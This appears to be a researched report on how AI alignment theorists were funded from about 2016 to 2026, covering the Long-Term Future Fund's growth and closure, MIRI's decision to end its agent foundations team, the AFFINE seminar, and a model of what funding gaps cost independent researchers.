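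This bar differed from the one Karnofsky had announced in 2023. Open Philanthropy had money to spare, so if it rejected a theorist in 2025, the reason was more likely doubt about the field, or an evaluator who could not judge the proposal, than a lack of funds. Both problems date back to the 2016 review, but in 2016 Open Philanthropy treated its difficulty in assessing the work as a reason to give MIRI something, and by 2025 it treated that difficulty as a reason to be more selective.

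The call was more open to individuals than one would expect from the 2022 grant figures. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay salaries for a single project lasting six months to two years. A theorist could therefore ask for two years' income, which offered far more security than a typical small grant. But the usual minimum was more than two and a half times the LTFF's median grant in 2022, so the call was a poor fit for someone who needed a few months to test an idea. Applicants with new approaches to superintelligence could seek planning grants of three or six months, though these also had to meet the high bar. A separate programme offered career development and transition funding to individuals at any career stage who wanted to work on the call's topics.

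Applicants began with a 300-word outline and could expect a response within two weeks. Staff aimed to decide on full proposals in about two months. Someone with three months of runway would have had almost none left by the time they heard back. The deadline was 15 April 2025, although Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) allowed late applications until 15 July, with a high bar and slower replies.

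When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that November, it turned its programmes into funds that other donors could support. It had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and had already directed over twice as much in 2025. A donor who values agent foundations could in principle support it through one of these funds, regardless of Moskovitz and Tuna's preferences. Habryka had doubted that this would work, because staff might still consider Moskovitz's reputation when advising other donors. New donors would not relieve the shortage of expertise either.

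In 2026 Coefficient Giving moved away from open applications in at least one part of its AI work. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance closed on 25 January, and staff decided to spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. The technical team has not gone as far. *Coefficient Giving*, a listing for trainee placements run by the research mentorship programme MATS, includes handling outside proposals and drafting part of a future call among the duties. The listing does not include a date or topics for that call.

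## The Long-Term Future Fund, from growth to closure

A $20,000 grant to test an idea was too small to interest Open Philanthropy, so a theorist who wanted one usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The LTFF depended on donations and on the spare time of a few people with other jobs. After FTX collapsed, it ran short of both money and time, and each shortage made the other worse.

### Growth on part-time labour

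In 2020 the LTFF had five managers and considered applications in three rounds a year. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the rounds with rolling applications. She thought this brought in good projects that other funders never saw. But managers could no longer plan around three busy periods, and had to track a separate deadline for each applicant.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, at least double the 2020 total, according to the fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021).

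| Period | Applications | Grants | Share funded | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | $1.3 million |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | $9.1 million |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% | $6.3 million |

The last row counts grants that managers approved, as reported by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. At the time of their report, the fund had paid out 141 grants worth $5.4 million.

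Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, applications roughly quadrupled and grants rose almost eightfold, so the fund was accepting a larger share of applications. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an even higher acceptance rate for January 2022 to April 2023, 37.4% of all applications, or 50% of those that managers did not reject at the outset. But its monthly averages imply almost 1,200 applications for 327 grants, a rate of about 28%. The published rate presumably excludes applications that were still undecided or had been withdrawn.

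Managers typically worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, was its only full-time employee. In a public Q&A in September 2023, Oliver Habryka estimated that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time year is about 1,900 hours, they had little more than three hours for each application.

Five permanent managers left while Bergal was at the fund, generally to focus on their other work. Replacements were hardest to find in technical alignment, because the people best able to judge research usually preferred to do research themselves. Bergal was not sure that good researchers should take on grantmaking at all, and admitted that this made her a poor recruiter.

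### Judging research that few people could follow

Habryka approved $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy to cover half of two years' income, and MIRI paid the other half. He had engaged little with Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and had found nobody else who could explain it to him simply. He relied instead on good references and Kosoy's contributions to online discussions, which he thought showed a deep understanding of alignment.

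Habryka also approved $220,000 for a year of work by Alexander Turner, partly on how training gives an AI system its values. Habryka disagreed quite strongly with most of the research directions Turner had chosen. But Turner had done good work in them and found more than Habryka expected. Habryka thought funders should especially reward research that proved them partly wrong.

According to Bergal and colleagues' account of these decisions, the LTFF did not count its own lack of knowledge against a proposal, whereas Open Philanthropy did in its 2025 call. A theorist could get LTFF money without convincing anyone there that the research direction was right. This approach required managers who knew people in the field well and had time to ask about them, and after 2022 the managers had much less time.

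### How the FTX collapse slowed decisions

Bergal blamed the slowdown on a structure that was already weak. Part-time managers were hard to hold to regular hours or deadlines, and rolling applications made the problem worse. Then FTX collapsed and more people applied. Decisions also became harder, because the field had less money and mistakes mattered more. At least one manager was fully occupied with the aftermath.

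One former manager gave a similar reason for leaving. They sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed EA Funds, and the collapse left them no time for the LTFF. They chose not to return because they had become sceptical of a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles" with little supervision. They wanted the fund to recruit more widely and hire people with more time, even if those people had less expertise.

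As experienced managers left, more of the work fell to Bergal. Usually only one manager examined an application, and Bergal checked the decision. She also assigned applications and tracked deadlines. New managers needed more of her help than experienced ones, so recruiting gave her little immediate relief. Managers also discussed grants with each other less than before, and in Bergal's words, a "lively epistemic forum" had become a "solitary grantmaking machine".

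The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, about the month John Wentworth had described in 2021. The mean over the fund's whole history had reached 54 days by the time Bergal announced she was stepping down. She warned that the mean was unstable, but the gap between the figures suggests that some applicants waited several months.

At the September session, Ryan Carey complained that the fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. He said applicants could wait weeks past that limit and have to send several emails to learn what was happening. He suggested that donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should perhaps look elsewhere. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, called this "very fair". Parikh disagreed because the fund had evaluated more than 1,000 applications at low cost and he had heard similar complaints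 about other funders. Someone with experience of conventional charity fundraising guessed that most foundations took three to six months.

Habryka replied that applications had increased about fivefold in one or two years, and Carey accepted that a temporary surge of that size could cause serious trouble. The fund's figures show a smaller increase over that period, from 35 applications a month in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023, and a fivefold increase only when compared with 2020.

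Hepburn, who ran the nonprofit AI Safety Support, cared more about certainty than speed. Hepburn argued that an applicant who expects an answer in 90 days and gets it in 85 is better off than one who expects it in 30 and gets it in 35. The fund could offer that certainty by returning to fixed rounds, each with a known budget and a decision date it could easily meet. Managers would rank applicants against each other and publish the total amount requested. Rejected applicants would then know how much a shortage of money had contributed to their rejection.

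A grantmaker answered that some of the most valuable grants needed a very quick decision, while others took a long time to evaluate. A fixed round would delay the urgent ones and force managers to reject some of the difficult ones. Hepburn thought that separate funds should serve these different needs. Several people told Hepburn that they had received grants but found the slow process so unpleasant that they did not reapply, and some left the field. The LTFF's acceptance rate would not reflect their decisions not to reapply.

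### More good applicants than money

For years, grantmakers had told Wentworth that they had more money than promising projects. On 19 July 2023 he reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that he had begun to hear the opposite in the previous month or two, including about the LTFF, which was paying for his own research (Wentworth, 2023). He suggested that applicants ask for less money, and thought that grants to train newcomers now made much less sense. His evidence was mostly word of mouth, but two of the year's grant rounds support his account.

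Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka ran, started with $5 million and received about 600 requests totaling roughly $150 million. Habryka found between $15 million and $20 million of projects that met the bar he had used for earlier LTFF and Survival and Flourishing Fund grants, and thought he could have found more with more time. He later told Hepburn that the round had distributed about $10 million, so between a third and a half of the funding he would once have approved was not granted. These projects went unfunded because the round lacked money, since Habryka had judged them by his old standard and wanted to support them.

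Lightspeed could have become a second source of small grants, but Habryka had not repeated it, and Hepburn asked why. The round had taken about eight months of staff time. Habryka estimated that he would need around $500,000 a year to continue, but few donors wanted to pay for grantmaking work.

The other round grew out of Nonlinear's emergency fund for FTX grantees. According to Nonlinear's *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (2023), applicants had until late May to submit a single proposal, which funders could browse in a shared database. This saved applicants from writing dozens of proposals but added no money. A commenter on Wentworth's post reported that both this round and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's had received far more applications than they could handle.

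The same participant blamed FTX. The Future Fund had given money widely and with a low bar, which started new projects and encouraged more people to enter the field. When it collapsed, those people applied to the surviving funders, as did organisations trying to replace lost FTX grants. The field's ordinary growth added more applicants.

The LTFF's figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to an average of 69 in 2022, so most of the growth began while the Future Fund was active. However, the LTFF had also switched to rolling applications, and AI risk had become a mainstream subject. The LTFF had helped create some of the demand itself. In June 2022 it gave $316,000 to MATS, then called SERI MATS, and a year later many of the programme's participants were applying to the LTFF to continue their research. Habryka thought these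 applications were unusually good.

### Open Philanthropy replaces its grant with a match

As demand grew, the LTFF was losing its most dependable source of income, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had provided a large share of the fund's budget and had recently covered all of EA Funds' operating costs. The two organisations also shared people. Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy, and her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures.

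In its 2023 organisational update, EA Funds said that it and Open Philanthropy had both wanted more separation since the Future Fund closed. They hoped that small projects would depend less on one funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Some LTFF managers had believed they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Parikh or Open Philanthropy's own staff thought necessary. Bergal would step down as chair, and Open Philanthropy would stop making a fixed grant. For six months it would instead give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million.

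Under the old arrangement, a donor who gave the LTFF $1 might have caused Open Philanthropy to give $1 less, a problem the match removed. Zabel wrote that the match was meant to strengthen the influence of people who had evaluated the fund for themselves, and was not necessarily a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy excluded the field's largest donors from the match because it did not want the LTFF to depend on them instead.

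This change came at a bad time for the LTFF. On 3 July the fund had $992,870 in reserve, enough for roughly one month at its recent spending of about $1 million a month. It put on hold the lowest-rated 40% or so of the grants that had met its bar. The change was not a judgement against the LTFF's grantees or a sign that Open Philanthropy had run out of money.

The fund did not tell everyone affected. In the comments on its payout report, one person said they had applied at the end of April, written twice over the next four months and heard nothing. Someone from the fund apologised for missing the emails. At the September session, Zhang admitted that the shortage was probably making delays longer, because managers were holding some grants until money arrived and trying to interest other funders in them. Zhang was also putting fundraising ahead of faster replies.

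Donors wondered why Open Philanthropy did not fund the best of these projects directly. Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied there. Open Philanthropy was short of grantmakers and had no open application process for technical safety research at the time, so its staff might never have seen the other applicants' projects.

### How far the appeal filled the gap

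EA Funds wanted the LTFF to spend $1 million a month. It expected ordinary donors to give $120,000 a month, which the match would raise to $360,000, leaving a gap of $640,000. It calculated that another $213,000 a month from donors, once matched, would close the gap. That calculation overlooked the limit on the match. Matching all these donations for six months would have required almost $4 million from Open Philanthropy, about half a million more than it had offered.

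The appeal that followed, by Linch Zhang (2023) and Parikh, took the limit into account. It also added $200,000 for operating costs, which brought the target to $6.2 million. The first $1.75 million from donors would bring in the full $3.5 million in matching funds, and donors would have to supply the remaining $950,000 without a match.

By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million. The match brought this to $3.3 million, or $550,000 a month. Zhang thought the fund was no longer severely short of money, though it could still have used another $450,000 a month. Donors had given $1.28 million by November, and they eventually gave enough to claim the full match.

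Applicants still found it much harder to get funding. From May 2023 to March 2024, managers approved about $570,000 of grants a month, down from about $810,000 a month over the previous sixteen months. The published acceptance rate fell from 37.4% to 19.3%. The share of applications rejected quickly also fell, from about 25% to 19%, so the lower acceptance rate came from managers turning down more of the proposals they had considered properly.

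### Projects just below the bar

The LTFF's scoring system shows how much an application's outcome depended on its date. A lead manager gave each application a score between −5 and +5, and colleagues sometimes added their own. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. According to the fund's August 2023 guide for donors, the threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 at the time of writing. It peaked around September 2023 and had returned to roughly its early-2023 level by the following spring.

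A project with a score of 2.3 would therefore have received money in October 2022 but not three months later. One with a score of 2.7 would have succeeded in June 2023, failed in August and probably succeeded again in spring 2024. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the first increase alone would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022, assuming that managers scored consistently.

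Zhang and Parikh sorted recent applications by score, picked some at random and blended them into fictional examples to show donors what more money would fund. One example was a computer science PhD graduate who wanted $85,000 to spend a year moving into agent foundations. The fund would have supported this person under its bar before November 2022, but in August 2023 it would have needed about $7.5 million over six months to fund applications ranked that low. The graduate had already received money to study machine learning safety "without substantial results", so the low rank may have had little to do with the choice of agent foundations.

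In November, Parikh and Zhang published fictionalised versions of the most promising applications they had recently rejected for lack of money. One came from a stronger theorist, who had written several well-received posts on alignment and wanted $130,000 for a year of independent work. The topics included reflective stability (whether an agent keeps its values when it revises itself) and formal corrigibility (the mathematical study of AI systems that let people correct them). Wentworth had recommended writing public posts of this kind to newcomers in 2021, but by late 2023 an applicant who had done so could come close to a grant and still not get one.

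A reader asked whether the fund ever offered such people less than they had requested. A manager said it did so fairly regularly, but that applicants' other options often made a 20% cut unattractive. Habryka usually aimed for 30% below industry pay, plus an extra 20% to 40% for self-employed people, who have to cover costs such as health insurance. After FTX collapsed, he considered whether much lower stipends would help the fund survive sudden losses of income. He had not decided, because lower pay would also drive away talented people.

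Managers saw no sharp drop in quality between projects just above the bar and those just below it. For borderline applicants, the size of the budget mattered more than doubts about the research. Funding was more secure for established theorists. During the same eleven months, Zhang and colleagues report, the LTFF approved $200,000 for a year of Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to describe the world with the same concepts. The grant was more than five times the average, despite Wentworth's suggestion that people ask for less. Cole Wyeth also received $50,000 for doctoral work on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, with about two-thirds of the money for tuition. Wyeth planned to extend the model to agents that can reason about and modify themselves.

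None of the nine borderline cases that the Long-Term Future Fund published in late 2024 was in agent foundations. The closest was a $65,000 project to measure how far language models behave as though they are pursuing goals. This is hard to interpret, since theorists may have applied less often, or their applications may have scored clearly above or below the funding bar.

### Why the fund closed

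People had discussed closing the LTFF long before it happened. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, written by a fund manager, describes serious talks in January 2022 about letting another organisation take over the fund's small grants. Nearly three years later, many of the proposed replacements had failed to appear, and others had closed quickly or served a narrower purpose. The essay argues that the LTFF needed well over $1 million a year to do its job. Half of $1 million would support only two to five full-time independent researchers. The fund manager also expected to fund more people who could already do useful research and fewer beginners, because courses and mentorship programmes now trained beginners.

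The LTFF announced its closure in August 2026. By EA Funds' count, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. It gave out about half of that money from January 2022 through March 2024, a period that included its greatest growth and its worst shortage of money.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explains that the fund closed because its managers wanted to do other work, some of which seemed more valuable than grantmaking. Other funders had also set up large programmes for technical research and career changes, so applicants had more alternatives than in 2017. Lack of money was not the reason, since the fund still had about $3.7 million and other donors were considering how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

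Parikh also defended the part-time model that Bergal had found hard to run. He thought full-time grantmakers spend too little time on research or building organisations to develop strong views, and so struggle to back good ideas that others overlook. But small grants take many hours to process, and he accepted that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which now housed EA Funds, benefited from people who could concentrate on this work. The LTFF's grantmakers brought judgement from working in the field, but they could not give the fund enough time. EA Funds chose a full-time team for the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

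Another of Parikh's reasons was that grants to individuals, including independent researchers, could be legally complicated for CEA, as could grants to for-profit companies or for work close to policy. A charity that pays an individual has to make sure the money serves a charitable purpose, whereas a registered charity that receives a grant is already legally required to spend it that way. Most LTFF grants caused CEA no difficulty, but the unusual ones, which included many of Parikh's favourites, took disproportionate time and created more risk. He found that he was gradually limiting the grants he considered so that they would suit CEA's procedures.

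An independent theorist could therefore lose a chance of funding even when the LTFF had money and believed in the research. Parikh considered CEA's caution reasonable but did not want to keep working under it. He noted that the successor could still make such grants and that CEA was trying to simplify the process.

The managers kept control of about three-quarters of the remaining money, some $2.8 million, for existing applications and other projects within the fund's scope. They planned to distribute much of it through Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, so that people the original donors had trusted would still help choose the grants. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund so that it could start making grants before raising money of its own.

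Lightcone waived its 5% fee on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that fees were the smaller issue, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Applicants who had allowed the LTFF to share their proposals did not have to submit a separate application to Lightcone Commons. Managers were still considering open applications for part of the remaining money. The LTFF no longer accepts applications or donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

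## MIRI closes its agent foundations team, 2024

A few alignment theorists had salaries at MIRI while their independent colleagues waited for decisions from the Long-Term Future Fund. Those salaries ended in June 2024, when MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team. MIRI could have afforded to keep the researchers, but its leaders no longer expected the work to produce enough in the time available.

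### How MIRI came to put advocacy first

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. Between 2017 and 2020 it put most of its effort into a separate, engineering-heavy programme. At the end of 2020, Nate Soares, who had co-written the original research agenda, judged that this programme had largely failed. MIRI then scaled back its alignment research and looked for a better plan, while supporting the agent foundations team on a smaller scale.

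In 2023 MIRI settled on a political strategy of getting governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. It thought such AI would very likely cause human extinction if anyone built it before knowing how to align it. MIRI (2024) later explained that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone far too slowly to prevent this. GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which suggested that even less time remained. Policymakers and the public were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum that year, Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was. MIRI still considered a political solution very unlikely, but more likely to work than any other plan it knew of.

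Research remained a priority for MIRI, below policy and communications. In April 2024 MIRI said in its newsletter that it was continuing to support various technical research programmes. One person at MIRI disagreed with the new ranking, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the long run and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theory for regulators to use.

### The decision and the options MIRI rejected

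Two months later, MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had set up the team and "sponsored" it, so its salaries depended on their confidence in the work. As AI advanced, both had grown steadily more pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results in time, and they had turned to other priorities.

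MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with restricted funding that MIRI could spend only on the project donors gave it for. MIRI already had this arrangement with AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop. A new focus might have saved the salaries but not the research. Sponsorship would have let the research continue for as long as the group could find its own donors. MIRI did not explain its objection to either option, beyond stating that parting ways "made the most sense".

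A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation for the closure. MIRI reported in December that it expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It had cancelled what would have been its first fundraiser since 2019 because its reserves were already larger than they had typically been when it asked donors for money. In June it had expected to have less than two years' reserves by December, but low spending and good investment returns made up the difference. A hypothetical team of five theorists on $120,000 each would have cost $600,000 a year, about a tenth of the $5.6 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2024.

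MIRI had other uses for that $600,000. It was hiring for communications and governance research, and it did not know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment work would also pay for advocacy. Even so, MIRI would have chosen a communications specialist over a theorist only because it now believed more strongly in communications. Outside donors would have paid for sponsorship, so it would have taken little from the reserves.

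MIRI had lost confidence in what the team could still achieve, but it continued to praise the team's past work. In the newsletter, it credited the researchers with "some stellar work", and a MIRI employee, speaking personally, later called the team "a slam dunk at the time". Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been much less impressed in 2016, though they had shared the worry about time.

### Why seek a pause and drop the research?

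A critic who commented on the newsletter found the decision surprising because MIRI wanted to stop AI development. The critic reasoned that a pause is useful because people can do something with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor research on problems it thought somebody had to solve. The objection is strong because MIRI said it gave up on the team for lack of time, which a pause would provide.

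Soares and Yudkowsky instead wanted to use a pause to find ways to make people more intelligent. Both thought that people at their current level of ability should not attempt to align superhuman AI. The critic had anticipated this answer, and argued that even if a later, cleverer generation solved the problem, it would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

A MIRI staff member replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. The leadership lacked "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought it was good that the field existed. MIRI was open to alignment projects whether or not their value depended on a pause. Another reader asked what alignment work might now qualify, and whether MIRI's bar for it was unusually high.

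The reply shows that MIRI had not abandoned alignment research in principle, but it leaves the critic's argument about time largely unanswered. If the leaders doubted only that agent foundations could produce results before superhuman AI arrived, they should have become more enthusiastic about it as they grew more hopeful of a long pause. They must have either thought a pause was too unlikely to plan research around or doubted that the programme would succeed even with many more years. The newsletter mentions only the shortage of time.

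Another commenter argued that MIRI should try to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights into alignment. On this model, a ten-year pause with no useful research is worth nothing, and doubling the rate of progress is worth as much as doubling the pause. Closing a team lowers the product only if the team was adding to the rate, and MIRI's leaders had come to doubt that it was. The commenter thought working on a pause alone made sense only if the pause would be nearly complete and indefinite, and saw no clear way to achieve that.

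Some readers expected the theorists to benefit from the split. One pointed out that donors who disagreed with MIRI's politics might now fund the theorists. But Habryka's doubts about Open Philanthropy concerned the theorists' work as well as their ties to MIRI.

### Demski without a job

Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, said in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* on 8 August 2024 that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone into the discussions that led to the team's closure, and later into grant applications and job hunting, so his research had begun to suffer while MIRI was still paying for it. He decided to take a break from worrying about money, "for my own sanity & happiness", and get back to work.

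Several people, some of them at MIRI, had told him he should carry on with roughly the same research. Some people at MIRI evidently still had confidence in agent foundations, even if the organisation's leaders had lost it.

He also set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters pledge monthly payments. He did not expect it to become his main income but would have liked it to, because he preferred being paid by many people who valued his work to regularly justifying it in grant applications. His highest support level was initially $50 a month. A reader warned that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to earn a salary, and suggested adding a $10,000 level, at which one supporter could pay for a researcher. When he added a $500 level, someone promptly signed up. Another reader recommended that he also apply through Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects,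 so that American supporters' gifts would be tax-deductible.

Independence gave Demski a chance to work more openly. For years MIRI had kept its research private by default, for fear of speeding up the development of dangerous AI. Demski accepted that some work should be secret, but highly secretive work had left him feeling somewhat burned out. He thought the lack of outside feedback slowed research considerably, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He now planned to write more in public and let others listen to some of his research calls. Openness also helped anyone in his position because funders could read the work. Demski already had a long public record, but a less well-known theorist leaving a secretive employer might have had little to show funders.

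### An umbrella for people with separate agendas

A commenter on MIRI's newsletter had spent several weeks trying to find the team a new home. The commenter had at first thought the closure was a really bad move and had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the research might prove critical and should be ready for a time when AI systems could help carry it out. After talking to the team, the commenter decided not to publish the letter. An organisation devoted to agent foundations could raise its own money, control its budget and choose its research, which seemed healthier than staying inside one that had lost hope in the work. Fiscal sponsorship looked likely to work out for most of the researchers.

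The team had not agreed on a leadership structure or a research agenda, however. The organiser expected to start with an umbrella body that hosted individual researchers, and hoped they would later form a more organised team. Another commenter agreed about the umbrella but thought it would be a mistake to try hard to agree on an agenda. The commenter thought the umbrella should make it easy for people to work together, and that a common direction would be a good sign if one emerged from their exploration, but that only administration clearly needed central organisation. The organiser mostly agreed, and did not want people to give up what seemed most promising to them for the sake of unity.

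This choice made raising money harder. An umbrella body can handle its members' paperwork, but members with separate agendas may still each have to persuade a funder. Sam Eisenstat, another theorist who had worked at MIRI, received support individually. In late 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $103,000 for Eisenstat's research. The entire sum came from one of the round's two specialised panels, which had three evaluators, while the six evaluators on the main panel recommended nothing.

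MIRI and Ashgro were the receiving charities for that grant. Survival and Flourishing Fund records list both in the same role for Eisenstat's programme in 2025, and only MIRI in 2026. MIRI thus came to provide one theorist with much the same service that it had decided not to provide for the team.

The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) is the body that fits the organiser's description. It does not appear among the fund's recommendations for late 2024, but in 2025 it received its first two grants from the fund, totalling $244,000, for "Technical Research" and "Algorithm Design". Eisenstat's separate programme received more than twice as much that year.

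The same records contain no grant under Garrabrant's name between 2024 and 2026. That does not rule out support through AFFINE or from private donors. In its announcement, MIRI had said only that Garrabrant would continue independently.

### AFFINE trains newcomers

In 2026 AFFINE's most visible activity was a month-long seminar for people new to alignment. Its creator, Mateusz Bagiński, had studied in 2024 under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent about seven years researching alignment at MIRI. Early in 2026 the seminar's organisers wrote that they had "just started", so the 2025 grants probably paid for other work under AFFINE's name.

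In AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), the organisers estimated how much of their full plan's value different budgets would achieve. They wanted to follow the seminar with an 11-month fellowship for about ten of the participants.

| Total budget | What it would pay for | Estimated share of the full value |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Bagiński's preparations while large funders decided | 6% |
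| $180,000 | The seminar | 44% |
| $240,000 | The seminar and a minimal fellowship | 70% |
| $1,616,000 | The seminar and the full fellowship | 100% |

By these estimates, the $60,000 that would add a minimal fellowship was worth nearly as much as the last $1.4 million. When a potential donor questioned this, an organiser known as plex replied that the minimal version would give perhaps three to seven fellows very small stipends and rooms in a cheap residence for researchers in Blackpool. He conceded that the estimates probably overstated what AFFINE could do with so little money.

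Benson-Tilsen urged donors to provide at least $240,000, arguing that people take years to learn how to approach the alignment problem and that much of what they gained in a month might be wasted without longer support. Benson-Tilsen was almost as pessimistic as MIRI's leaders and guessed that alignment was too hard for humans to solve any time soon, but still thought that anyone who wanted to fund alignment research should consider AFFINE one of the best options.

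Johannes C. Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research, worried that participants would study existing work to avoid the harder task of thinking for themselves. He wrote that learning linear algebra may be difficult, but at least the path is clear. Bagiński answered that people needed to know which approaches had failed, and why, before attempting their own. He planned to teach research skills too, but did not expect most participants to acquire them.

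A private funder paid for the seminar, which ran from 28 April to 28 May in a chateau in the Czech countryside. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, invited others to take part remotely. The thirty people who attended in person learned mainly by teaching one another, using an app where they could list the topics they were willing to explain. The mentors included Demski, who gave a talk by video link, and Mayer, who joined despite his doubts.

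AFFINE's organisers wanted participants to think about the foundations of the subject without worrying about results. This was difficult, according to *AFFINE: a retrospective*, because participants kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted from them. Halfway through, the organisers called a compulsory meeting to tell everyone to stop concentrating on presentable output. A month after the seminar, participants rated its effect on their own understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. AFFINE had not expected them to produce new research by then.

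The seminar gave Demski and other established theorists some teaching and might eventually give them colleagues, but it did not give former MIRI researchers the institutional home that people had discussed in 2024. The organisers had not started their longer fellowship by that summer. AFFINE was then asking donors to pay its three core staff the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar, planned for January. It received $10,000 for this work.

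## What a funding gap costs a researcher

Abram Demski had gone a little over a month without pay when he asked for support in August 2024. A gap like that can be an inconvenience or end a research career, depending on the researcher's savings, how quickly funders decide and how likely they are to say yes. A simple model with hypothetical figures shows how these factors combine.

### The odds of staying funded

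Suppose a theorist has one grant, each renewal succeeds with the same probability p, and a single refusal ends the theorist's career. The first period is certain to be funded, the second is funded with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of funded periods is therefore 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p), and the chance of n renewals in a row is pⁿ.

| Chance of each renewal | Expected funded periods | Chance of four renewals in a row |
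|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6% |
| 80% | 5 | 41% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |

If each grant lasts six months, a theorist with an 80% chance of renewal each time can expect two and a half years of funding on average. The typical theorist gets less, because a few who stay funded for many years raise the average. One in five loses funding after the first grant, and almost half never receive a fourth.

The length of each grant matters as much as the odds of renewal. With the same 80% chance of renewal, two-year grants would give the theorist an expected ten years of funding instead of two and a half.

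In reality p changes over time. It should rise as a researcher publishes good work, and it falls for everyone when funders have less money, as it did in 2023. A researcher may also keep working after a refusal by living on savings and applying again.

### How much a researcher needs to save

Suppose a researcher applies to k funders one at a time, starting a months before the current grant ends, and each funder takes d months to decide. If only the last funder accepts, the researcher goes kd − a months without pay and needs enough savings to cover living costs for that time.

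The example below uses John Wentworth's 2021 income of about $90,000. Wentworth warned in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that being independent means self-employment "and everything that goes with it". In the United States, that includes paying both the employee's and the employer's share of payroll taxes, a total of 15.3% of most earnings, on top of income tax. Self-employed people also usually buy their own health insurance. The example's figures for insurance, income tax and living costs are assumptions for a single person.

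| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Grant | $90,000 |
| Self-employment tax | −$12,700 |
| Health insurance at $600 a month | −$7,200 |
| Federal and state income tax | −$11,000 |
| Living costs at $3,800 a month | −$45,600 |
| Savings | $13,500 |

Before income tax, this grant is worth about the same as a $76,000 salary from an employer who also pays for health insurance. The grant has to be about 19% larger than the salary to break even, and that doesn't count paid holidays or a pension. Oliver Habryka's allowance of an extra 20% to 40% for self-employed grantees therefore looks reasonable but not especially generous.

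During a gap the researcher still has to pay for insurance, so each month costs $4,400. The next table is for a researcher who applies one month before the grant ends, is rejected, and then succeeds with another funder.

| Time each funder takes | Months without pay | Savings needed |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 | $4,400 |
| Two months | 3 | $13,200 |
| Three months | 5 | $22,000 |

Wentworth's one-month decisions would have made this gap easy to survive. If decisions took two months, close to the Long-Term Future Fund's later average, the gap would use up almost everything the researcher saved in a year, leaving $300 at the start of the new grant. Someone on a six-month grant would have saved only $6,750 and would run out of money halfway through the gap. If decisions took three months, the researcher would need about 20 months of funded work to save enough.

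The researcher could shorten the gap by applying earlier. But someone who applies three months before a six-month grant ends has only three months of work to show, and a funder may reasonably want to see more. The researcher could also apply to both funders at once, which would cut the gap from three months to one if each takes two months to decide.

### Why a second funder helps less than it seems

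A theorist who can apply to two funders seems much safer than one who depends on a single fund. If each funder independently refuses half of all applications, the chance that both refuse is 25%. The chance of continuing therefore rises from 50% to 75%, and the expected number of funded periods rises from two to four.

That calculation fails if one funder follows the other. If the second funder always reaches the same decision as the first, the theorist has a 50% chance of getting nothing, the same as with one funder, and has spent time on a second application.

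| How the second funder decides | Chance that both refuse | Expected funded periods |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 25% | 4 |
| Copies the first half the time, otherwise independently | 37.5% | 2.7 |
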